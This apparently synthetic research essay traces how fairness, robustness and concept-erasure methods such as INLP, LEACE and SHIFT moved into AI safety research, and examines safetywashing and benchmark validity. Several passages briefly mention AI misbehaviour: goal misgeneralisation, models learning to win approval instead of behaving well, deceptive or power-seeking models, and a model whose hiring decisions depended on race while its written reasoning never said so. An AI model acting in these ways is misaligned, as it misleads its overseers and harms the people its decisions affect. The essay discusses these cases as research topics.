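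REx is mathematically close to group DRO. According to *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), Krueger and colleagues presented it as an extension of Sagawa and colleagues' method. Group DRO covers every mix of the training groups, with weights between 0 and 1. REx also allows negative weights, to prepare for changes larger than any seen in training. In the earlier example, if the weights can go as low as −0.5 but must still add up to 1, Model A's worst case is 1.5 × 40% − 0.5 × 5% = 57.5%, and Model B's is 1.5 × 15% − 0.5 × 10% = 17.5%. These are scores for comparing models, not observable error rates. They penalise a large gap between groups more heavily than group DRO does.

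A researcher in the catastrophic-risk branch therefore already knew the related mathematics. It is less clear whether it would have helped with CoinRun. In the original experiment, every training level had the coin at the end, so there was no group of exceptions for group DRO to weight or for Creager and colleagues' method to find. REx needs groups whose losses differ, so it can't make up for a missing group either.

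These methods look more promising when training contains a few exceptions that the agent neglects. Langosco and colleagues created such a case with a mouse in a maze by letting the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the top-right corner. The mouse often still headed for the corner, although this no longer always led it to the cheese. Treating the positions away from the corner as a separate group, and training on the worst group, would directly test whether fairness methods can reduce goal misgeneralisation.

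### When robustness makes a model less fair

The word "robust" covers two aims that can conflict. Classical robust statistics protects an estimate from unusual data points by giving them less influence. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues gives more influence to points with high losses, because they may come from a minority whom the model serves badly. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, since an attacker can add false data that looks like a minority group. They left open whether an algorithm can resist such an attack and still protect groups it can't identify.

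A better-known conflict concerns *adversarial training*, a common defence against altered images. The developer makes small changes to each training picture that increase the model's loss as much as possible, then trains the model on the changed pictures. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that this defence helps some kinds of picture much more than others.

The pictures came from CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers in each of ten classes. Before the defence, the attack fooled the model on every picture in the four classes below.

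| Class | Error on normal pictures, ordinary training | Error on normal pictures, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Cats gained the least protection and lost the most accuracy. The accuracy gap between cats and cars on normal pictures grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. But adversarial training roughly tripled the error rate for cats, dogs and cars alike, with a smaller proportional increase only for ships, so the wider gap doesn't show that it affected cats disproportionately. Xu and colleagues call the original differences between classes negligible, yet the ordinary model already misclassified cats about six times as often as cars.

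Their mathematical argument is meant to show that the problem goes beyond a general loss of accuracy. They consider two classes of data, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. They prove that, in this simple case, the best attack-resistant straight-line classifier makes more mistakes on the harder class than the best ordinary one does, and fewer on the easier class. The results on pictures only partly match the theory, because adversarial training increased errors even for easier classes such as cars and ships.

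Object classes such as cats and cars have no claim to equal treatment, but Xu and colleagues applied to them the idea of equal accuracy from fairness research, including Buolamwini and Gebru's audit. They suggested that a face-identification system might protect some ethnic communities less well than others. That is plausible, but differences between object classes don't establish it. A demographic group usually contains examples of every class the model predicts, so differences in accuracy between groups needn't follow the same pattern as differences between classes.

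Xu and colleagues proposed limiting how far any class's error could rise above the average, on both normal and attacked pictures. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) offered an alternative that balances both the class a picture comes from and the class an attack pushes it towards, and reported a significant improvement. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) reviewed several such methods and still judged the results unsatisfactory.

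All three of these papers aimed to make results more even across classes of image. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023), whose title changes one word of the original, looks at fairness between groups of people instead. It tests models on data about income, credit and criminal reoffending, and reports error rates separately for Black and white people. It considers attacks meant to make a model's decisions less fair as well as attacks meant to make them less accurate. If a bank defended its lending program only against attacks on accuracy, an attacker could change which applicants it turned down without lowering its overall accuracy.

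## How methods for removing bias reached safety research

Since at least 2016, fairness researchers have been trying to remove information about gender from the numbers that language software uses to represent text. Safety researchers now make similar edits to language models and test some of them on data from fairness research. Citations and shared authors connect most of these studies, though some of the safety researchers' tools have other origins.

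### A direction for gender

Language software can represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers that gives the word a position in space. Words with similar meanings end up close together, and the differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "queen".

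*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that this arithmetic also reproduces stereotypes. In vectors trained on Google News, subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" leads to "homemaker". The researchers generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he". For 29 of these, at least five out of ten crowdworkers judged that the analogy reflected a gender stereotype.

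To find a gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. They then calculated the direction that best summarised the ten differences. If $v$ is that direction, with length 1, and $x$ is the vector for a word, this formula removes the gender component:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose $x = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $x \cdot v$ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from $x$ leaves $x' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The new vector has no component along $v$, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

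The real vectors had 300 dimensions. Bolukbasi and colleagues edited the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as "receptionist", but kept the gender of words such as "queen". They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" would be equally close to both.

### What the edit left behind

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the distances between neutral words. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations.

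Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of this bias remained after the edit. They took the 1,000 words that had originally leaned most strongly male or female and sorted them automatically into two clusters by position. The clusters matched the original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 words also predicted which way 4,000 others had leaned with 88.9% accuracy.

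This is possible because the edit hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "caregiver" and "receptionist". Gonen and Goldberg warned that a program for sorting résumés could use such associations to favour men. Their tests show that the information is still there, but do not show that any particular program would use it.

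### Hiding gender from linear classifiers

Gonen and Goldberg then worked with Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, on a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It finds the directions automatically:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff.
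2. Remove the direction the classifier relies on, using the formula above.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat until linear classifiers do no better than guessing.

After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. The type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used also did no better than chance, but a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. INLP is designed to protect only against linear classifiers, and even that protection may fail on data unlike the data it was fitted to.

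Each round of INLP also removes a dimension that may contain useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only one direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2023) proved that a linear classifier trained in the usual ways can learn nothing about group membership if and only if every group has the same average vector. Its method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible.

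An invented example shows the limits of this guarantee. Suppose half of group A is at −1 on a line, half is at +1, and everyone in group B is at 0. Both groups average 0, so ordinary linear training learns nothing. But the rule "anyone away from 0 is in group A" is always right. If the groups are the same size, even a cutoff at 0.5 is right 75% of the time, although ordinary training would not find it.

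*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks to catch more of what linear methods miss. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

### Testing the edits on biographies

Ravfogel et al. and Belrose et al. both tested their methods on Bias in Bios, a dataset that Maria De-Arteaga et al. presented in 2019 at the fairness conference now called FAccT. It contains nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. A classifier has to predict the profession, and the "gap" measures how differently it performs for men and women. For example, it might recognise 90% of male professors but only 70% of female ones.

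With vectors from the language model BERT, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, with the profession classifier refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

Refitting the profession classifier to the edited vectors undid about two thirds of LEACE's improvement. Ravfogel and colleagues had described a weakness that may explain this. An edit can hide gender across the whole dataset but leave it detectable within one profession, such as nursing. To reduce this problem, they trained each round's gender classifier on people from a single profession.

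### From fairness to interpretability

Belrose and colleagues also wanted to use LEACE for interpretability. If removing a concept makes a model perform worse, the model was probably using it. They removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several language models. In one of them, LLaMA 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no measurable effect.

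INLP would have done too much damage for this. In a test on a single layer of BERT, it removed 360 dimensions and still did not fully hide the parts of speech, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) brought the Bias in Bios dataset into research on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended. They worried that an advanced model trained on human feedback might learn to win approval instead of behaving well, because both earn the same reward in training. Open Philanthropy grants for alignment research partly funded their work.

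They built a small version of this problem by training a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. As in the original CoinRun experiment, the training data contained no exceptions to this pattern for worst-group methods to emphasise.

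The classifier used the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues split this activity into features with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that describe it as a combination of a few patterns, many of which people can interpret. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person look at the text that activates each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
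3. Switch off the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data.

They found 67 important features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as those that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. Switching these off made a large difference:

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
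| Irrelevant features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The final classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its training data included no male nurses or female professors. But the model was tiny, and a feature that responds to female pronouns is easy to recognise. *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (Marks, 2024), a post on the Alignment Forum, presents SHIFT as a step towards using interpretability to reduce existential risk. Marks expects the method to fail on harder problems, because a person may be unable to tell a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans".

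### Back to hiring

A year later, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied discrimination itself in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models real résumés, with the names changed to suggest a different race or gender, and asked them to decide which job applicants to interview. They also told the models not to discriminate.

These instructions worked well in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, the gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the demographic signal.

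Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal activity of four open models. For a single direction $v$, the edit is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot v - b)\,v$$

This is the 2016 formula with a target value, $b$, halfway between the averages of the two groups. With the earlier example and $b = 0.5$, the result is (1.1, −0.2), whose component along $v$ is 0.5. The edit moves every applicant to the same midpoint along $v$. Setting the component to zero had badly damaged some of the models.

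The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group, although Karvonen and Marks had calculated the directions from a different, synthetic dataset. On a general knowledge test, three of the models lost 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the fourth lost 3.7.

These results are more directly relevant to discrimination than tests of whether a classifier can recover gender, because they measure decisions. But the applications usually lacked a detailed job description, and the study compared only Black with white applicants and men with women. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it to correct a closed commercial system.

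Karvonen and Marks got the edit from research by Thomas Marshall, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose on why language models refuse requests. Belrose also led the work on LEACE. Belrose's role in both is better evidence of transfer than the formula, which is basic linear algebra that safety researchers could have found in a textbook. SHIFT is less directly connected to fairness methods. Marks and colleagues say a study of an image model inspired it, and their sparse autoencoders come from other interpretability research.

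### What the later papers cite

The reference lists contain parts of this history:

| Citing work | Bolukbasi and colleagues | Gonen and Goldberg | Bias in Bios | Ravfogel and colleagues | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Marks and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Karvonen and Marks | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the three cites Gonen and Goldberg's 2019 paper, although all cite Ravfogel and colleagues, who discuss it at length. A count of direct citations would also show no link from Marks and colleagues to the 2016 paper.

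The missing citations matter most for Karvonen and Marks. Gonen and Goldberg had already warned that hiding gender would not stop a résumé classifier from using cues related to it. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, De-Arteaga and colleagues had also found that deleting names and pronouns from the biographies did not eliminate gaps between men and women. Karvonen and Marks made a similar point about anonymous résumés and college affiliations without citing either paper. This may be a mild case of the rediscovery that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about, although Karvonen and Marks cite newer work on how language models infer personal traits.

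People also carried knowledge between the fields. Adam Kalai worked on both the 2016 paper and *Bias in Bios*. Yonatan Belinkov worked on *Shielded Representations* and then on *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

### A dataset without its original purpose

De-Arteaga and colleagues created Bias in Bios to study bias in what their title calls a "high-stakes setting". Marks and colleagues used it because they needed a task with one intended and one unintended signal, and gender was already labelled. In a similar experiment on pictures, background colour would have served almost as well. Marks and colleagues used only two of the 28 professions and did not discuss how a biased classifier might affect a woman looking for work.

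Researchers in another field can use a dataset without sharing the concern that led to it. Some of that concern remained here, since Marks and colleagues reported accuracy for the worst-served group and Marks later studied hiring. But a citation count would record their use of the biographies the same way whether or not they cared about discrimination.

### Whether fairness researchers use the newer tools

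The improved methods kept some connection to fairness research, because Ravfogel worked on both INLP and LEACE. In 2025, Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan also used an interpretability method to remove information about race from two language models. According to Karvonen and Marks, this roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

In November 2026, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used LEACE as its main method for removing sensitive attributes from the vectors of large general-purpose models. It distinguished hiding an attribute across a whole dataset from hiding it within each category of the task. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed this problem among people in the same profession.

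A month earlier, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) had taken the same methods further into interpretability. It treats LEACE and a successor, SPLINCE, as special cases of a general way to describe and edit concepts inside a neural network. The mathematics works for any concept, so a reader can follow the paper without knowing that these methods developed partly from attempts to remove gender stereotypes.

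These examples show that the exchange continues in both directions, but they don't show that it is common. Many fairness researchers study commercial systems from the outside, so they can compare decisions but can't edit the model.

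## Whether the shared "AI safety" label helps or hinders exchange

Methods for red teaming, worst-group training and removing bias moved between the groups because researchers changed jobs, reused a dataset or read their neighbours' papers. These exchanges did not depend on a shared label. The "AI safety" label might still make them more frequent by bringing in money and giving researchers somewhere to meet. It might also do harm if it hides real differences or lets ordinary improvements in AI pass as progress on safety. Good evidence shows that labels can mislead people about what a test measures, but there is very little evidence on whether they change whose work researchers read.

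### What a common name can bring

Funders who worry about catastrophe sometimes pay for work on fairness. Coefficient Giving, for instance, helped fund the Stanford research on worst-group training. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) questions some widely used tests for bias. Angelina Wang, a co-author, acknowledges money from Coefficient Giving and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also backs catastrophic-risk research. *Whose Safety?* accuses AI safety of ignoring racism against Black people. Silva did most of the work on it during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics. A broad idea of "safety" may have made these projects easier to fund, though they might have been funded anyway.

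Conferences can also bring the groups together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both fields in its name, and Roytburg and Miller praise it as "an inaugural act of unification", but they note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. The groups could also meet at SaTML, a small meeting on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It doesn't have the word "safety" in its name, so a shared venue doesn't need that label. But Roytburg and Miller's collection has only 130 papers from SaTML, compared with 890 from the fairness conference FAccT.

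A common term should make work easier to find and could help conference organisers send a fairness paper to a robustness reviewer, but only if researchers use it. Almost none of the papers on racial harm in Silva and Oduro's collection describe that harm in safety language, so a reader who searched for "AI safety" would probably miss most of them.

### Cooperation without agreement

Other fields have had labels like "AI safety". In *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, Rip and Voß (2013) explain how a word such as "nanotechnology" can link research that has little else in common. An umbrella term starts as a loose proposal connecting several kinds of research to something the public cares about. If funding programmes and research centres adopt it, the term becomes part of how science is organised. It then attracts money for new fields, but also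 pressures researchers to show that their work is relevant.

An umbrella term can bring in specialists whom a narrower name would leave out. Britain's research councils planned a £486 million initiative on ageing that would cover everything from physical frailty to quality of life, and "ageing research" could include people whom "biogerontology" would not. Umbrella terms can also stay in use after projects under them fail. In the 1990s, governments invested in projects for an "information superhighway", and when some of these failed, the governments blamed the circumstances and invested in more.

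Rip and Voß don't discuss AI, but "AI safety" fits their description quite well. The promise of preventing harm can support all three groups, which gives them a reason to present their work as safety research. They can do this without learning from each other, just as a chemist and a physicist can both get funding from a nanotechnology budget without reading each other's papers.

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) addresses exchange more directly. It describes a zoology museum in Berkeley whose director, Joseph Grinnell, relied on amateur collectors, hired hands, a wealthy patron and university administrators. These people cared about the same animals and places for different reasons, and they cooperated without settling their differences. Star and Griesemer call such shared things *boundary objects*, which are flexible enough for each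 group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise.

The museum succeeded partly through flexibility and partly because Grinnell made everyone follow precise rules for collecting and recording specimens. In a later article, *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star (2010) complained that people who borrowed the idea had focused on flexible meaning and neglected the working arrangements around it.

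By that standard, "AI safety" is a poor boundary object, because people can use the term without sharing any data or procedure. The Bias in Bios dataset is a much better one. Fairness researchers use its biographies to study discrimination, and Marks and colleagues used them as a small model of misalignment, but both groups work with the same texts and labels. If Star and Griesemer are right, shared datasets and tests should help exchange more than a shared name does.

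### Safetywashing

The best-known charge against the label comes from researchers who are themselves worried about catastrophe. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), several of them at the Center for AI Safety, use the word *Safetywashing* for presenting a general improvement in AI as an improvement in safety. They tested how easily this could happen:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as exams and maths problems.
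2. They combined these into one capability score, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68, and Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 0.4 low. Here are some of their results, regrouped by the community most interested in each test. A higher score always means a safer model.

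| Community | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | BBQ, questions with a clear answer | 0.77 |
| Fairness | Discrim-Eval, decisions about loans and similar cases | 0.33 |
| Fairness | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Robustness | ImageNet-A, photographs that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Robustness | Images altered to fool a classifier | −0.42 |
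| Catastrophic risk | GPQA, science questions used to study oversight | 0.78 |
| Catastrophic risk | MACHIAVELLI, avoiding power-seeking in text games | −0.46 |
| Catastrophic risk | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

(The two image tests used a separate set of vision models, with ordinary accuracy as the measure of capability.)

All three communities have at least one test on which a company could score higher just by building a more capable model. They also have tests on which more capable models do no better, or do worse. A benchmark's topic is therefore a poor guide to whether it measures something separate from capability, and the "safety" label is an even worse guide.

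The choice of formula can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy because it also improves when a model is right more often. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy.

Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why capability research gets labelled as safety research: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. These explanations are plausible, but the paper's correlations don't test them. The correlations show how easy safetywashing would be, not how often it happens. The best example in the paper is Google DeepMind's use of the unambiguous questions in the BBQ benchmark as a safety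 measure, although the benchmark's creators had included them only for comparison with the ambiguous ones.

Ren and colleagues' remedy also has a drawback for robustness research. They want "AI safety" to mean goals that are separate from general progress, because companies will pursue general progress anyway. But someone who depends on a medical model is safer when it makes fewer mistakes, whether or not the improvement came from general progress. Under the stricter definition, a good deal of reliability research would lose the label and perhaps some of its funding.

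### What later tests found

Later studies mostly support the warning about labels. Desai and colleagues grouped 56 benchmarks by what their creators said they measured and ran them on 53 models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. After the researchers dropped eight unreliable benchmarks, those for capabilities generally agreed in this way. Benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders.

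Because the bias tests agree only weakly, a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the others. This doesn't prove that the tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated problems. The scoring method also mattered, as benchmarks that used a language model as the judge resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did.

For example, a model's score on BBQ, a test of bias, may also depend on how well it reasons. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might say "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so some apparent progress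 on fairness may be progress in reasoning.

Tests of AI agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for agent safety. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B did best at not completing harmful tasks but worst at recognising harmless records of agents' behaviour as harmless. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in such records, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

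They also found that small samples can give misleading correlations. There seemed to be a trade-off between two of the benchmarks when they tested seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chatbots is larger, but their weaker correlations may still be unreliable.

The confusion extends to the measure of capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend towards dangerous behaviour, measures general capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between that rating and safety. Ren and colleagues had used the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, as a test of alignment.

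These studies all examine whether a name fits a test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying exchange in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks. They write that distribution shift and unequal harm to vulnerable groups "rarely transfer" from robustness and ethics research into safety evaluation. Only five benchmarks fell into their category for problems that researchers know about but safety tests usually ignore.

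That number probably understates the borrowing, because Yu and colleagues put each benchmark in one category. They count an ordinary test for known stereotypes as covering a known risk, even though it deals with a fairness problem. Still, their definition of safety included every kind of harm, and they found that established problems from the neighbouring fields were often missing.

### The dispute over "alignment"

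"Alignment" has followed a similar path. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to research on catastrophic risk around 2016. Other researchers then adopted it for different purposes, and Jha and colleagues now distinguish three:

| Ideal | What people want to align | What they want to align it with |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A model's behaviour on particular tasks | The developer's intentions |
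| Social judiciousness | Systems as people actually use them | A social or moral standard |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very advanced AI | Goals that don't lead to a takeover |

This may explain why Ren and colleagues found correlations of 0.62 and 0.79 between capability and two tests of "alignment" that measure which answers people prefer. We would expect such correlations if alignment means doing tasks well. But it is misleading to offer the same scores as evidence that an advanced system won't seek power.

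Jha and colleagues go further and argue that the ideals can conflict. Reducing false statements may benefit society by limiting the spread of misinformation, but someone worried about a takeover may object that the same work could help a deceptive model better understand its situation. Jha and colleagues therefore want major conferences to have separate submission tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. They call Roytburg and Miller's proposals for unifying the fields premature.

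Roytburg and Miller had taken the opposite view some months earlier, when they proposed joint tracks. If they are right, sorting papers more finely would make researchers even less likely to read papers from other fields.

Jha and colleagues are right that "alignment" is too vague for choosing reviewers. An expert on reward hacking may not be able to judge a study of how people use a welfare system. But their claim that no single ideal can unite goals that sometimes conflict seems too strong. When a drug relieves pain but can damage the liver, doctors weigh both effects with the single goal of making the patient healthier.

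If a method reduces one kind of harm but worsens another, reviewers who specialise in the first may not notice. A conference could ask specialists to check the method and add one reviewer from a neighbouring field to look for side effects.

### On whose terms

In a 2023 *Science* editorial titled "AI safety on whose terms?", the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that technical experts shouldn't decide alone which risks count or whose values a safe system should follow. They also argued that safety depends on institutions and people as well as on models.

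Silva and Oduro cite an interview in which Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". If the field ranks risks this way, a fairness researcher who adopts the "AI safety" label may lose every argument about priorities. The existential-risk framing can also put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned.

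The ranking isn't fixed, however. Under NVIDIA's safety framework, an independent ethics committee must review cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale." Fairness researchers might get more rules like this by working under the "AI safety" label than outside it.

### A safety method that harmed minority dialects

One case shows why it matters who looks for side effects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways to stop GPT-2, an early language model, from producing offensive text. (They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues who studied adversarial training.) The methods were:

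- training the model further on inoffensive comments
- using a classifier to steer the model's internal activity as it writes
- combining its predictions with those of a second, smaller model
- writing ten versions and keeping the least offensive one

The researchers then measured how well the model could still predict harmless tweets. They used *perplexity*, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. The steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 for tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

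Detoxification also made the models worse at African-American English. Before detoxification, perplexity on it was about three times as high as on White-Aligned English. With the two-model method at a very strong setting, it was almost 400 times as high. That is an extreme case, but stronger detoxification widened the gap with the other methods too. Crowdworkers who compared completions of 100 half-finished tweets found that the detoxified models wrote less offensive text, but were more likely to go off topic when the tweet was in African-American English.

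The data caused this. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often label harmless examples of it as toxic, and many toxic comments name the minorities they attack. The methods therefore taught the model to avoid the dialect and the names along with the abuse. A model that identifies a bird by its background uses the same kind of shortcut.

Detoxification is a safety method with a fairness problem that robustness research can help explain. Xu and colleagues use the language of all three groups, and one of the possible remedies they cite comes from the Stanford researchers who developed worst-group training. Silva and Oduro nevertheless list a 2021 detoxification paper from the same conference, almost certainly this one, among those whose abstracts present racial harm as an ethics issue. Both the safety and ethics labels are fair, because Xu and colleagues describe safety as the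 aim of detoxification and a loss of equity as the damage it does.

At least one major safety-training paper, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, cites the study as a warning that reducing toxicity can have side effects. That paper helped establish training on human feedback as the usual way to make a chatbot. Its own tests covered toxicity and stereotypes but did not include the study's test on dialects.

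A single citation can't show what safety researchers did in general. That would require collecting all the later papers on safety training and checking which ones cite the study and which ones test dialects. But the problem didn't go away. Silva and Oduro mention a 2025 paper which found that alignment training also harmed racialised users, and that paper also presented the harm as an ethics issue.

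### When governments dropped the word

In 2025 two governments changed the name and scope of their AI safety institutes, which looks like a natural test of whether the label protects work on bias. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had discussed racial bias in AI-generated pictures in an early report, became the AI Security Institute that February. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute continued to study some effects on society, including how well chatbots change people's political views.

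In March 2025, *Wired* reported that the US institute's new instructions to its outside partners no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness". The institute had previously encouraged work on discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth, but now asked partners to reduce "ideological bias". It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In September, the center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for security flaws and for how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, a kind of bias that most fairness researchers do not study.

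The American renaming can't have caused the change in the institute's work, which came three months earlier. A new administration wanted different priorities and later changed the name. Britain had also changed government. The Conservatives set up its institute in 2023, and Labour, which took office in July 2024, announced the new name and scope together, so their effects can't be separated. Both cases show that governments can quickly drop fairness from an institute's work, but not that keeping the word "safety" would have prevented this.

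### What would show cause

The rest of the evidence doesn't show whether the label changes who reads whom either. The number of safety papers grew much faster than the number of ethics papers after 2023, but chatbots became popular at the same time, which could explain the difference. The benchmark studies cover only tests, and the detoxification example is a single case. Measuring the label's effect would require comparing a subfield that adopted it with a similar one that didn't.

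*Machine unlearning*, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data, might be suitable. Researchers have used it to protect people's privacy, and safety researchers now use it to remove knowledge about weapons. Suppose we measure how often catastrophic-risk papers cite work on unlearning, relative to the number of citations expected by chance, and do the same for another privacy topic that never adopted the safety label. These numbers are invented:

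| Topic | Ratio before | Ratio after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, which adopts the label | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| Another privacy topic, which doesn't | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.10 |

The estimated effect of the label is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so two thirds of the increase would probably have happened without it. This assumes that both topics would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and the analyst should check whether they did so in earlier years. The analyst should also select papers by method, since a search for "safety" would find more unlearning papers after the change just because more of them used the word.

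Even then, researchers may have adopted the label because unlearning had become useful for safety. In that case, the new use would explain the citations better than the label would. Comparing many subfields would help, but an experiment would give clearer evidence. Researchers from all three groups could see the same abstracts, with the word "safety", "fairness" or "reliability" added at random, and choose which papers to open. This would measure only first impressions, but any consistent difference would be due to the word.
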